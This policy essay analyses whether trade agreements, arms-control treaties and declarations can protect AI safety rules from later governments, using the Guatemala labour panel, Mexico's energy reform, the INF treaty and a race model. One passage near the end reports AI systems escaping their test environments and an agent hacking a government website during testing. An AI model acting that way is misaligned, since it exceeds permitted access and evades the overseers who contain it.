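A dispute panel examined similar wording in a case the United States brought against Guatemala. Their trade agreement, which also includes four other Central American countries and the Dominican Republic, required each member to enforce its own labour laws. A member broke this duty only if it failed to enforce them through a sustained or recurring course of action or inaction, and did so "in a manner affecting trade". The United States complained that Guatemala had let employers ignore court orders, including orders to reinstate dismissed workers.

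Guatemala argued that the United States had to prove a change in prices or trade. The panel rejected this in its report, published by the USTR, the US government's trade office, reasoning that an employer that saves money by ignoring the law might keep the savings as profit, and that exchange rates or material costs could hide any effect on prices. But it also refused to treat every failure to enforce the law in an exporting industry as a breach. The United States had to show that the employer competed in trade with other members and that the failure had given the employer some competitive advantage.

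The United States lost even though the panel did not demand precise figures or company records. Guatemala had failed to enforce court orders at eight worksites, affecting 74 workers, according to the conclusion quoted in International Economic Law and Policy Blog's *The CAFTA Guatemala Labor Panel Report* (2017). The panel found a competitive advantage at only one of them, a clothing manufacturer that no longer had to worry about its workers organising. Other clothing firms had avoided paying back wages, but the United States had not shown roughly how much this saved them. It also had not shown that shipping companies at a port passed enough of their savings on to exporters. One employer was not enough to prove a recurring failure that affected trade.

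The panel ruled in June 2017. The International Labor Rights Forum's *Wrong Turn for Workers' Rights* points out that this was nine years after trade unions first complained. That is longer than two four-year terms in office.

An AI safety rule could run into the same problem. Suppose a government stops enforcing a duty to protect unreleased models against theft. Its developers save money, but a foreign government would have to show that the saving gave them an advantage in some product the two countries trade. The harm it fears, a stolen model, has little to do with competition. Negotiators can reduce this difficulty by shifting the burden of proof. Under the labour chapter of the US–Mexico–Canada Agreement (USMCA), which replaced the North American Free Trade Agreement in 2020, a panel must presume that a government's failure to meet its obligations affects trade unless that government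 proves otherwise.

### Mexico reverses its energy reform

The effect on trade was much easier to see in Mexico. A 2013 constitutional reform opened the country's oil and electricity industries to private and foreign companies, which then built wind farms, solar parks and gas-fired power stations. The USMCA's "ratchet" clause is close to a textbook attempt at lock-in. The lawyer Machorro explains in *Power Play* that, under this clause, a country that opens a sector to foreign investors may not close it again.

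Andrés Manuel López Obrador became president of Mexico in 2018 and set out to restore the dominance of two state companies, the electricity supplier CFE and the oil company Pemex. In July 2022 the United States requested formal consultations, and Canada did the same a day later. According to Machorro, the Americans objected that Mexico gave CFE's electricity priority on the grid; delayed, refused or revoked private companies' permits; gave Pemex alone extra time to supply cleaner diesel; and favoured the state companies' customers when allocating space in gas pipelines. The United States complained in USTR's *United States Requests Consultations Under the USMCA Over Mexico's Energy Policies* (2022) that these measures harmed American companies and American-produced energy. By some estimates, Mexico risked up to $30 billion in retaliatory tariffs.

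The 75-day consultation period ended without a settlement, which allowed the United States to request a dispute panel, but it never did (Opportimes, 2025). One expert quoted by the Wilson Center, a Washington research institute, took the slow talks as a sign of a kind of non-aggression pact between the two governments through 2024. The United States also needed Mexico's help with migration, which a trade fight could have jeopardized.

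Mexico's own institutions held the president back more effectively. In April 2022 his proposed constitutional amendment on electricity failed to win two-thirds of the lower house. In early 2024 the supreme court found measures favouring the state companies unconstitutional, according to BNamericas' *Mexico's energy policies, constitutional reforms endanger USMCA benefits*. But his party and its allies won a large majority that June, and his successor, Claudia Sheinbaum, enacted a constitutional amendment in October. Laws passed in March 2025 reserve for the state at least 54 percent of the electricity fed into the grid, and replace the independent energy regulators with a body under the energy ministry.

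López Obrador had proposed the same 54 percent in 2021, before the United States and Canada complained, so their pressure did not change the central number. Their pressure may have softened other parts of the policy. His 2021 proposal would have cancelled existing private permits, whereas the 2025 laws let them run until they expire. Fear of investors' claims could explain that concession just as well.

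Part of the difficulty was what the USMCA covers. It recognises Mexico's ownership of its oil and gas and its right to change its constitution, which gave the Mexican government an argument on oil. The complaint about electricity looked stronger, but even a strong complaint has little effect unless it goes to a panel. In the illustrative model used earlier, an open breach had a 40 percent chance of a penalty, which may be too high when the complaining government wants something else from the offender.

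The United States returned to the subject in June 2026, when energy was on the agenda for its talks with Mexico (González, 2026, *EU y México debatirán sobre agricultura y energía*). In July it declined to extend the USMCA, so the three countries must review the agreement every year until it expires in 2036 (El Financiero, 2026, *EU rechaza extender el T-MEC*). Gante (2026), in *La reforma energética de 2024 enfrentará un escrutinio constante*, noted that the yearly reviews will expose Mexico's energy policy to repeated scrutiny and that energy companies may need up to 30 years to recover an investment.

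Regular reviews give the United States more chances to apply pressure, but the prospect of avoiding its tariffs may now be a weaker incentive to comply. *North America Trade Deal Faces Yearly Review* (Mendoza, 2026) reports that by November the United States was charging 50 percent tariffs on about $20 billion of goods from Canada, its fellow complainant against Mexico. A government that expects tariffs whatever it does has less reason to keep an unpopular promise.

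### Trade rules that protect the absence of AI rules

Trade agreements can also make it harder to adopt an AI safety rule in the first place. Article 19.16 of the USMCA bars a member country from demanding access to the source code of software owned by a company from another member, or to an algorithm expressed in that code, as a condition for importing, selling or using the software. The article is meant to stop governments from forcing foreign companies to hand over trade secrets.

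The article makes an exception for regulators and courts, which may require a company to make its code available for a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action or court case, with safeguards against disclosure. The article also doesn't apply to government purchasing. The agreement also has general exceptions for measures necessary to protect life or health, and for measures that a country considers necessary for its essential security.

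Suppose Canada wanted to inspect American AI models before they were sold there. It could require each model to pass tests in which examiners send it questions and study the answers, because such tests don't involve the source code. After an accident, a Canadian regulator could demand the code of the model involved. A law requiring every developer to submit its code before release would be legally riskier, because the exception covers "specific" inspections. Canada could argue that each review is a specific inspection, and no panel has settled the point. Its case would be weaker if the law sent the code to private auditors, because the exception mentions only regulators and courts.

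It is also unclear whether the article covers a model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Programmers don't write these numbers, so they may be neither source code nor an algorithm expressed in it. An inspector looking for dangerous capabilities would often learn more from the weights than from the code.

The USMCA article protects only companies from other member countries, so the United States remains free to inspect its own developers. The United States negotiated the article during Trump's first term. In October 2023 the Biden administration withdrew American support for similar rules in talks at the World Trade Organization because it wanted to remain free to regulate technology companies, but the USMCA article stayed in force. The EU–UK agreement has a similar ban but gives regulators more freedom, with provisions for certification procedures and for protecting people's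 safety online.

### Tariff threats against digital rules

Since 2025 the United States has also used tariffs against foreign digital rules that no panel had ruled in breach of a trade agreement. In February 2025 Trump signed a memorandum threatening tariffs in response to foreign taxes and regulations aimed at American technology companies. On 27 June he broke off trade talks with Canada over its tax on large digital companies. Canada dropped the tax two days later, just before the first payments were due. A previous Canadian government had introduced the tax, so foreign pressure made a later government undo a rule it had inherited.

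The EU has given up less. In a joint statement in August 2025, the EU and the United States promised to address "unjustified digital trade barriers", and the EU confirmed that it would not charge online services for using telecoms networks. The statement did not mention the AI Act, and the EU insisted that its digital laws were not negotiable. In November, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked lower steel and aluminium tariffs to changes in those laws. In December, the USTR threatened fees and restrictions on European service companies and named several possible targets, including the French AI developer Mistral. The EU has since delayed parts of the AI Act, but European companies had also asked for that, so it is hard to say how much the American threats contributed.

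Smaller partners have accepted more explicit limits. In an October 2025 agreement, Malaysia promised not to make American companies hand over source code as a condition of doing business there. The next month, South Korea promised that its rules on online platforms would not discriminate against American firms. In February 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency powers Trump had used to impose many of his tariffs did not authorise them. He can still impose tariffs under other powers, and has done so on Canadian exports.

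Trade pressure favours whatever the larger partner wants. A small country could use a trade agreement to protect its AI safety rules if the United States or the EU wanted those rules to survive, but its dependence on trade makes the rules easier to remove if the larger partner wants them gone.

### When a rollback frees a rival

Governments have little to threaten each other with under a human rights treaty, because one government's abuse of its citizens gives the others no reason to abuse theirs. A limit on the most powerful AI models would be different if the United States and China both accepted it, because each would hold back on condition that the other did. If a new American president lifted the limit, China would be free to lift its own, and the president would have to consider that even if he thought AI was safe.

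The same rivalry makes a limit adopted by one country alone fragile. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if only the United States stopped, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. The case for repeal would grow stronger each month as the American lead shrank.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe the incentives as a game between two powers. If both keep the limit, each gets a value of 1. Once one side breaks it and the other finds out, they race. Let W be the value of winning the race, d the chance that the race ends in a catastrophe for both, and q the chance that the side that broke the limit first would win if there were no catastrophe. Losing and catastrophe both count as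 0. Breaking the limit first is then worth W × (1 − d) × q, and keeping it is better if

W × (1 − d) × q < 1.

Aarne and Petrie consider a case where W is 1.5 and d is 10 percent. The limit then holds as long as the first side to break it has less than about a 74 percent chance of winning. The table sets this chance, q, at 60 percent and shows what each choice is worth to one country. If both sides break the limit at once, each has an even chance of winning.

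| | Rival keeps the limit | Rival breaks the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Country keeps the limit | 1 | 0.54 |
| Country breaks the limit | 0.81 | 0.68 |

Each country does best by copying its rival, so either mutual restraint or a race can last, even though both sides would prefer restraint. If q rises to 80 percent, breaking the limit first is worth 1.08, and the agreement becomes unstable.

In the model, reciprocity could also lock in a limit under a new president who sees no danger at all (d = 0). If the president values victory at 1.5 (W) and the country has a 60 percent chance of winning (q), breaking the limit is worth 0.9, and the president should still keep it. Few other commitment devices would give a successor who rejects a rule's whole purpose such a strong reason to keep it. But if the president values victory at 2, breaking the limit is worth 1.2 and the protection fails. It could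 also fail if the country is already far ahead, since that raises its chance of winning.

Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that their model treats losing the race as being as bad as a catastrophe, although most governments would much rather lose to a rival than be destroyed. This assumption makes restraint look more stable than it is. If losing were worth 0.3, for instance, the limit would hold only while q stayed below about 68 percent.

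Reciprocity also protects only rules that a rival cares about. China, for example, would be unlikely to speed up its AI development because the United States had stopped requiring companies to report accidents.

### The treaty on intermediate-range missiles

In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. They destroyed 2,692 by 1991, and inspectors from each side visited the other's bases and factories until 2001. The treaty survived the collapse of the Soviet Union and several changes of president in both countries.

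In 2007 President Vladimir Putin complained that other countries were building missiles that the treaty banned Russia from having, and said Russia would find it hard to stay in the treaty unless they joined. Russia could have left on six months' notice, but that would have freed the United States to deploy new missiles too. According to US intelligence, Russia instead broke the treaty in secret. It first tested a new cruise missile at banned ranges from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed only for missiles meant for ships or aircraft. It then tested the same missile over shorter distances from a mobile launcher. Together, the tests let Russia develop a mobile missile with a banned range.

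Russia began these tests in the late 2000s, but the United States did not publicly accuse it until July 2014. Russia denied the charge and made accusations of its own. Barack Obama stayed in the treaty and tried to persuade Russia to comply. Donald Trump complained that China was free to build missiles that the United States could not build under the treaty. In February 2019 he gave notice of withdrawal, citing the Russian missile, and Russia immediately suspended its own participation. The treaty ended on 2 August, and the United States tested a previously banned type of missile 16 days later.

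Reciprocity partly succeeded, since fear of the other side's response probably helped keep Russia from leaving the treaty openly. But it did not prevent secret violations, and it gave the United States a reason to leave once it believed that Russia was cheating. Russia then said it would not deploy missiles of the kind the treaty had banned unless the United States did. It dropped that promise in August 2025, citing American deployments.

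### Why rivals need to be able to check

A country can respond to a rival's rollback only if it knows about it. Open repeal is easy to see, but a hostile successor could also leave the limit in law and quietly let one company exceed it. Slow detection gives that company more time to build a lead, which raises q in the model. Several years passed between Russia's first tests and the public accusation. In AI, even a six-month delay could be decisive if the leading countries were that close. Satellites can often detect a missile launch, but a forbidden training run may look from the outside much like any other work in a data centre.

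A government's ability to respond quickly to cheating also matters. Aarne and Petrie compare agreements that only monitor AI chips with agreements that require chips to block forbidden uses. They suspect that monitoring would often be more stable, even though it makes the limit easier to break. If one government secretly got around the blocks, its rival's chips would still be locked, and the cheating government could build a longer lead. Requiring long notice before withdrawing helps protect other treaties from later governments, but it could have a similar drawback here if it kept a country bound while its rival cheated.

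Verification would also protect a limit that both sides were obeying. A president who wanted to leave could accuse China of cheating, and without inspections neither China nor the president's opponents at home could easily disprove it.

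## Voters, companies and officials who defend a commitment

A foreign government may overlook a broken commitment because it wants something else from the country that broke it, as the United States seems to have done with Mexico's energy laws. People inside the country can be more persistent in defending the commitment. When Latvia's parliament voted to leave the Istanbul Convention, protesters in Riga and Latvia's president did more to stop the withdrawal than any other state did.

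A treaty lets defenders of a policy argue that the country gave its word, which can persuade even someone who dislikes the policy. Senators in the Philippines used the death penalty protocol this way. Many treaties also require governments to report to an outside committee every few years. Campaign groups can tell the committee what the government left out, then use the committee's criticisms at home.

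Companies and officials may also come to depend on the rules. American manufacturers that had invested in substitutes for older refrigerants wanted the Kigali Amendment's phase-down to go ahead. Officials who inspect companies and write the treaty reports know better than most what a repeal would undo. A hostile government can transfer or dismiss those officials, but it has less control over a company that has already built a factory.

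Business support is often too weak to save an agreement. In 2017 Apple, Google, Microsoft and other large companies took out newspaper advertisements urging Trump to stay in the Paris Agreement, and ExxonMobil wrote to the White House in support of staying. He announced the withdrawal anyway. Few of these companies stood to lose much money from the withdrawal, so they had little reason to keep opposing it.

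### Who has a reason to mobilise

In *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009), Beth Simmons argues that people use a treaty to press their government only when they stand to gain something they value and are free enough to organise with some chance of success. People in stable democracies can organise easily but already enjoy most of the rights in a human rights treaty, while people in stable dictatorships have much to gain but little chance of getting it. Simmons found that treaties improved rights most in the countries between these extremes.

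People in a stable democracy who had no reason to campaign for a right may fight hard to keep it when a government tries to roll it back, but only if they notice that they are losing something. Women who rely on a shelter know what a cut to its funding would mean for them. Hardly anyone would feel the loss of a rule on testing AI models for dangerous capabilities, though the developers who paid for the tests would notice the savings immediately.

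Opponents of a treaty can mobilise too. Duck of Minerva (2013), a political science blog, highlighted this point in the work of political scientist Stephen Chaudoin. Kenya joined the International Criminal Court in 2005, and the court later pursued six prominent Kenyans over violence after the 2007 election. In a January 2012 poll, 82 percent of people in the Nyanza region were happy that the court was pursuing the six, compared with 44 percent in the Central region, where one of the accused had strong support. In March 2013, voters elected two of the accused as president and deputy president.

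### What voters do when a leader breaks a promise

Political scientists use the term "audience cost" for the public support a leader loses by making a commitment and then breaking it. Historical cases are a poor measure of this loss, because leaders who expect to lose a lot of support usually keep their word. Researchers therefore use survey experiments, in which they give randomly chosen groups different versions of a story.

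*The Foundations of Domestic Audience Costs* (Tomz 2009) describes an experiment in which 1,127 American adults read about a country that invaded its neighbour. In one version, the US president stayed out of the conflict, and 33 percent disapproved. In the other, the president threatened to use force and then did nothing, and 49 percent disapproved. The empty threat raised disapproval by 16 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from 10 to 22.

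Politicians seem to expect this reaction. Tomz and three students gave 47 British members of parliament a similar story about a prime minister. Of those who read about an empty threat, 59 percent thought most voters would disapprove, compared with 15 percent of those who read that the prime minister had stayed out. This is useful evidence because voters' disapproval can deter only a leader who expects it, but the sample was very small.

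But a military threat is different from a treaty. A voter might dislike the empty threat because it was a threat, or because the president then failed to fight. In *Promises or Policies?*, Chaudoin (2012) tried to separate dislike of a broken promise from dislike of the policy itself. He told about 3,500 Americans that a president had restricted imports of metal brackets to protect jobs at a US company. Some also read that the restrictions violated trade agreements with Europe and that Europe would sue. Approval was 68.8 percent among people who read no argument against the restrictions and 58.0 percent among those who read about the agreements.

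He also asked respondents whether the government should encourage or discourage international trade.

| View of international trade | Approval with no argument against | Approval after reading about the agreements | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encourage it | 57.6% | 52.4% | −5.2 |
| Neither | 73.5% | 59.5% | −14.0 |
| Discourage it | 95.2% | 88.9% | −6.3 |

Chaudoin concludes that broken agreements mainly bother people who have no firm view of the policy, but the table is weaker evidence for this than it looks. His significance tests imply a standard error of about 7 points for the middle group's change and about 5 points for each other group's. The changes for the middle group and for supporters of trade differ by about 9 points, with a standard error of about 9, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

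A second experiment supports the same conclusion, though. Reading about the agreements cut approval by about 10 points among people who answered the questions as before, but by only 2.4 points among those who had first answered questions linking trade to job losses. People's views on trade also predicted their approval much better than the argument they had read did, although neither predicted it well.

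If Chaudoin is right, a treaty protects an AI rule best while most voters have no settled opinion about it. Once political parties have taken sides, the people most likely to object that repeal would breach the treaty are those who would have opposed repeal anyway.

Criticism from abroad can also help a treaty's defenders. Tingley and Tomz, in *The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance*, found that American public support for complying with the Paris Agreement rose when foreign countries shamed the United States over it. Shaming worked better against partial compliance, so it may help when a government keeps a rule but neglects to enforce it. But *Strategies of Contestation*, which tested government responses to alleged violations of agreements on torture, trade and chemical weapons, found that a government's response can reduce the backlash, within limits set by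 its supporters' preferences.

### When leaving is the policy

A successor who withdraws lawfully doesn't break the treaty, so voters may judge withdrawal differently from a breach. *Public support for withdrawal from international organizations* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2024) reports four experiments on this in the United States. The researchers first asked some respondents about international organisations that sometimes fall short. About 65 percent preferred to stay and 35 percent to leave.

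In two of the experiments, 1,824 people chose between invented presidential candidates whose traits varied at random. Republicans were about 5 points more likely to choose a candidate who favoured leaving such an organisation, while Democrats were 6 to 10 points less likely and independents 4 to 5 points less likely. A Republican president might therefore gain support within the party by leaving.

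The other two experiments tested whether a good reason makes withdrawal more popular. In the first, 12 percent of people supported leaving an economic organisation when they read no reason to leave. Support rose to 25 percent when they read that the organisation harmed US security, worsened the effects of globalisation or cost too much. In the second, with 2,826 participants, support rose less, by about 6 points, when a candidate said the organisations didn't serve American interests.

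Some participants in the second experiment instead read a deliberately dull reason, that the organisations' headquarters needed to move. The appeal to national interests did significantly better than this reason on only one of four measures. A president who wants to leave an AI agreement may therefore not need a very persuasive case.

Announcing an exit can also change public opinion. Arias and her colleague Lotem Bassan-Nygate surveyed Americans shortly before Trump's second inauguration and questioned some of them again after he announced the second exit from the Paris Agreement. Republican support for the agreement had fallen by 9.3 points. A treaty's defenders may therefore lose some of their supporters after a government announces its exit.

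### A promise somebody else made

Unlike the president in Tomz's experiment, a successor who leaves a treaty is breaking someone else's promise. The new leader can say that the treaty was a mistake from the start and that voters knew about the plan to leave it. If the leader campaigned on repeal, keeping the treaty would break a promise to voters, so their preference for consistency could even work against the treaty.

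Chaudoin's experiment comes closer to the successor's situation, because he didn't tell participants which president had made the trade agreements. In a follow-up with about 500 people, he tested three reasons for objecting to the breach: that the United States would be breaking its promise, that Europe would retaliate, and that a court would find the restrictions illegal. Each reduced approval by 10 to 12 points, although the result for the broken promise was not quite statistically significant.

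Opponents can argue that breaking an agreement is illegal or would bring retaliation, even if the new leader didn't sign it, but these arguments must be believable. If a treaty has no court and retaliation isn't likely, its defenders can argue little except that the government is breaking a promise, and a new leader can disown a predecessor's promise more easily than dismiss the other two arguments.

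### What happens when the leader changes

Military alliances provide more direct evidence, because many outlast the governments that made them. In *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments*, Leeds, Mattes and Vogel (2009) studied alliances between pairs of countries from 1919 to 2001. Non-democracies were more likely to break an alliance before it was due to end when a new leader drew support from different groups in society than the previous leader had. The study found no such link in democracies.

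This is encouraging for lock-in, since a commitment meant to bind a successor has to survive a new leader with different supporters. But different supporters don't always want a different foreign policy, and the main parties in many democracies agree about their alliances. An alliance can also remain in force after one side has stopped taking it seriously.

Parties that oppose a commitment sometimes come to accept it. West Germany's Social Democrats opposed joining NATO in 1955. They accepted membership in 1960, after a heavy election defeat, and kept the country in the alliance when they led the government from 1969. An opposition party that wants to look ready for office may decide that fighting an established treaty would lose it too many votes.

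Governments also seem to choose alliances with their successors in mind. In *Democratic Reliability, Precommitment of Successor Governments, and the Choice of Alliance Commitment*, Mattes (2012) compared defence pacts, which commit future leaders to close military cooperation, with looser promises to consult. Using data from 1945 to 2003, she found support for the idea that governments choose defence pacts when they expect to lose power soon and their likely successors want something different, provided the pact doesn't burden them too much. This matches Moravcsik's theory in a field far from human rights.

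Foreign governments may also distinguish between a country and its leader. *Trust and Cooperation Through Agent-specific Punishments* (McGillivray and Smith, 2000) models this with two countries that repeatedly choose whether to cooperate. Each gets R a year if both cooperate and P if neither does. A country that fails to cooperate when its partner does gets T that year, where T > R > P. δ, between 0 and 1, measures how much a country values next year's payoff compared with this year's.

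Suppose first that one betrayal ends cooperation between the countries for good. Each then keeps its promise if

δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

With T = 4, R = 3 and P = 2, the threshold is one half. Now suppose that partners punish only the leader who broke the promise and cooperate again as soon as that leader is gone. Citizens then have a reason to remove the leader, and they will do so if the cost of removal, K, is small enough:

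K ≤ (R − P) × δ / (1 − δ).

A leader who expects this has to weigh the gain from cheating against the loss of office. If holding office is worth Ψ a year, the leader keeps the promise if

δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − R + Ψ).

When Ψ = 3, the threshold falls from one half to one quarter, so even a fairly short-sighted leader will cooperate. The model also predicts that leaders will be more trustworthy if voters can easily remove them.

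Punishing only the leader has an advantage for a treaty aimed at a successor, because the new leader starts with a clean record and has a personal reputation to lose, whoever signed the treaty. But the model assumes that all citizens value cooperation equally. If a majority elected the leader to leave the treaty, they won't remove the leader for leaving, so the threat of removal disappears. Punishing only the leader also makes leaving less damaging for the country, since its partners will forgive it after the next change of government. However, Schmidt's data on treaty exits suggest that this forgiveness is far from automatic, because partners' reactions varied little when the leader changed.

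### Support for AI rules

In a Gallup survey from spring 2025, 80 percent of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed AI development. Large majorities of both Democrats and Republicans agreed, so a president who openly abolished such rules would be going against many of his own party's voters.

But survey answers don't show how much people care. A voter who favours AI testing may still choose a party that would end it, because they prefer that party's policies on prices or immigration. Trump ordered a wave of withdrawals from international bodies in January 2026, although Just Security, a legal website, argued from several years of polling that Americans hadn't wanted them.

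Leading AI companies have taken different positions, and some have changed theirs. In 2023 OpenAI suggested that the most advanced AI might eventually need an international inspection agency like the one for nuclear energy. The following year it opposed a California bill on AI safety, arguing that the federal government should set such rules. Anthropic endorsed a later California law in September 2025, and in February 2026 it gave $20 million to a political group that supports AI regulation. Meta refused to sign the EU's voluntary code for developers of general-purpose models in July 2025, while Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed it.

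A company may support a binding rule, but not the one a treaty was meant to protect. Developers often want one national standard instead of many state laws, and that standard could be weaker than a state law it replaces. They may also favour international rules mainly because these would restrain their competitors. The firms that sell safety tests would probably be the most reliable corporate defenders of a testing law, but they are much smaller than the developers who buy the tests.

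Voters who support safety rules may not support international obligations. In a 2024 survey by the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, about three-quarters of American voters, including most Republicans, favoured an international agency to regulate large AI projects. But a survey can't reproduce a campaign in which a president calls the agency a threat to American sovereignty. The experiments on withdrawal suggest that this argument would appeal to many Republicans, including some who want AI tested. A treaty could therefore reduce support for a popular domestic rule by turning a question about safety into one about foreign control.

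## AI safety rules reversed or delayed since 2025

The United States dropped several AI safety rules in 2025, although most Americans wanted to keep such rules. The EU has since delayed and loosened parts of its AI Act, and Britain has repeatedly postponed a bill that its governing party promised before taking office. To judge from these cases whether international commitments protect safety rules, we need to know whether a commitment required each rule and whether anyone used that commitment to defend it.

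### What happened to each part of Biden's order

Biden's 2023 order gave federal agencies more than 100 tasks for its first year, and in October 2024 the White House reported that the agencies had finished them all on time. Many were one-off jobs, such as writing a report, which a later president can't undo, though he or she can ignore the results. The order's continuing duties were easier to end.

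The strictest rule in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report to the government under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that lets the president direct industry for national defence. A company that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations had to tell the Commerce Department about the training, how it protected the model from theft and the results of its safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report them too. In September 2024 the department proposed a regulation requiring developers to report every quarter, but had not finished it when Trump took office. Companies no longer had to report once he revoked the order. The statute is still in force, so a later president could try to use it again.

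The United States had signed but not ratified the Council of Europe's AI convention. Ratification would hardly have helped, because the convention does not require governments to collect reports from developers. The G7's code of conduct does not require this either. No other signatory of the convention seems to have cited it to object to the revocation.

Measures that agencies had already adopted under Biden's order stayed in place after Trump revoked it. Three days later, Trump issued a second order, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). It required officials to identify every action taken under Biden's order that might obstruct American dominance in AI, and to suspend, revise or rescind it, or propose doing so. Where they could not do so immediately, agencies had to grant every exemption the existing rules allowed, which let them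 stop applying much of a rule before legally repealing it.

At first, nobody outside the government knew which policies would be dropped. Biden's order had led to visa policies meant to attract AI specialists, and the American Immigration Lawyers Association wrote in *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that it was unclear whether Trump's order would end them.

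Trump's second order singled out two memoranda from the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies. One required safeguards for the government's use of AI, and the other covered its AI purchases. The office replaced both in April 2025 but kept much of their content. Agencies still had to appoint chief AI officers, and to test AI systems and assess their effects before using them for important decisions, although senior officials could waive these requirements. A 2020 statute required guidance on the government's use of AI, so the office could not withdraw the old memoranda without replacing them.

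Two security measures also outlived Biden's order. Biden had used the order to amend a 2015 order that declared a national emergency over foreign cyberattacks. Trump had not revoked the 2015 order, and in March 2025 he told Congress that the emergency remained in effect, according to the White House. Biden's order had also produced a framework under which federally funded researchers would buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders for dangerous sequences. Trump wanted stronger screening, and in May 2025 he told officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, but they missed the deadline.

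### The safety institute gets a new name

The US AI Safety Institute tested models for dangerous capabilities. Biden's government announced it two days after his 2023 executive order on AI and placed it inside the Commerce Department's standards agency. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let it test their models before release. That October more than 60 companies and nonprofits, including both developers, asked Congress to make the institute permanent by statute, but Congress did not pass such a law.

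The US AI Safety Institute's future depended entirely on the next administration. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He told it to focus on national security risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and to guard American companies against burdensome foreign regulation. It kept its voluntary agreements with developers.

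The new administration changed the centre's mission rather than abolishing it. The Seoul Declaration did not require any country to have a safety institute. The centre probably survived because developers found it useful and the administration wanted to know whether models could help attackers. Britain made a similar change without a change of government when it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

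### The chip export framework

A week before Biden left office, his administration issued a framework to control the worldwide spread of advanced AI. According to Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*, it would have required licences to send certain advanced chips to any country and created the first export controls on model weights. Close allies would have faced few limits, most other countries caps on how many chips they could buy, and China would have remained shut out. The framework was partly a safety measure because it would have tied access to large numbers of chips to security standards for the data centres that held them.

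Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Framework. On 13 May, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the framework and that its enforcement officials had instructions not to apply it. The formal notice and a replacement would come later, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Framework* (2025). The decision not to enforce the framework was enough to free companies from it before the compliance deadline.

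No treaty required the framework. The United States coordinates export controls with 41 other countries through the Wassenaar Arrangement, but the arrangement is non-binding and leaves licensing to each member. Many foreign governments were glad that the Trump administration rescinded the framework. The EU had complained in January 2025 that the framework would limit chip sales to some EU members, and the administration justified the rescission partly on the grounds that the framework would damage American diplomacy. Lock-in relies on other countries to object when a government removes a rule, and they won't object to the removal of a rule that mainly restricts them.

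### A refused statement and a forgotten signature

In February 2025 about 60 countries and organisations, including China, endorsed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI at a summit in Paris. The United States and Britain refused. Vice President JD Vance warned at the summit against excessive regulation, while Britain said the statement was too vague about global governance and did too little on national security.

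The statement was not binding, so the refusal did not undo any rule, and signing would not have protected one. A year later the same series of summits produced a declaration much closer to the American position. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, pointed out that the New Delhi text stressed "industry-led voluntary measures", whereas the first summit's declaration had focused heavily on safety. A political declaration can't hold a large country to its earlier policy, and the country's new government can help write the next declaration.

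Trump has left Biden's signature of the Council of Europe convention in place, and the Dutch Treaty Database lists no American renunciation. He could have announced that the United States did not intend to join, as George W. Bush did with the International Criminal Court in 2002, and he was willing to leave dozens of other bodies in January 2026. But the signature obliged the United States only to avoid defeating the convention's purpose, and his administration could repeal domestic AI rules without doing that. The signature might be more useful to a later president who supports the convention, because that president could send it to the Senate without signing again.

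### The White House accord of September 2026

By 2026 the Trump administration was taking more interest in the safety of advanced AI. Khan (2026) reports in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that it issued an executive order on advanced AI "innovation and security" at the start of June, the same week that two members of Congress, one from each party, were circulating a draft federal AI bill. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that officials met the leading AI companies in August to try to end confusion about how the government would regulate the most capable models.

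On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Meta and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Euronews' *Top AI and tech firms sign 'morally binding' accord to 'self-police' development* (2026) linked it to pressure from the public and lawmakers after a series of incidents in which AI systems escaped their test environments. A week earlier, OpenAI revealed that one of its agents had hacked into an Australian government website during testing. The incidents and domestic pressure seem to have led the administration to act, and no international commitment played a visible part.

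In the one-page accord, the companies say they "believe" that each of them "should" adopt four layers of controls and audits, including independent evaluators and oversight by company boards. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, they firmly promise only to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. The accord has no legal force, although Trump called it "morally binding".

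Biden had obtained similar but more detailed promises from seven companies in July 2023, listed in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*. Trump had nothing to revoke, because the promises were made by the companies. They did not stop him from ending the reporting duty that Biden had placed on some of the same companies.

A later president who disliked the accord could ignore it or make it risky for the companies to cooperate. Competitors that agree on how to develop their products may break antitrust law. The Council on Foreign Relations suggests that companies could read Trump's signature as a sign that federal enforcers would tolerate joint work on safety. A successor could signal the opposite, and company lawyers might then advise against sharing anything.

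A later president who wanted stricter rules would also get little from the accord directly, because no court can enforce a company's statement of what it believes it should do. But if the companies do hire auditors and agree on standards, Congress could write the arrangements that work into law, and the auditors would have a financial reason to defend them. Either a statute or the auditors' support would protect AI safety much better than the accord itself.

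### The EU delays a law and ratifies a treaty

In spring 2026, the EU delayed part of its AI Act and ratified the Council of Europe's AI convention. The European Parliament approved the convention in March by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). On 7 May, negotiators for the Parliament and the member governments agreed to amend the AI Act. On 15 May, the EU ratified the convention and declared that it would apply the convention to companies through the AI Act.

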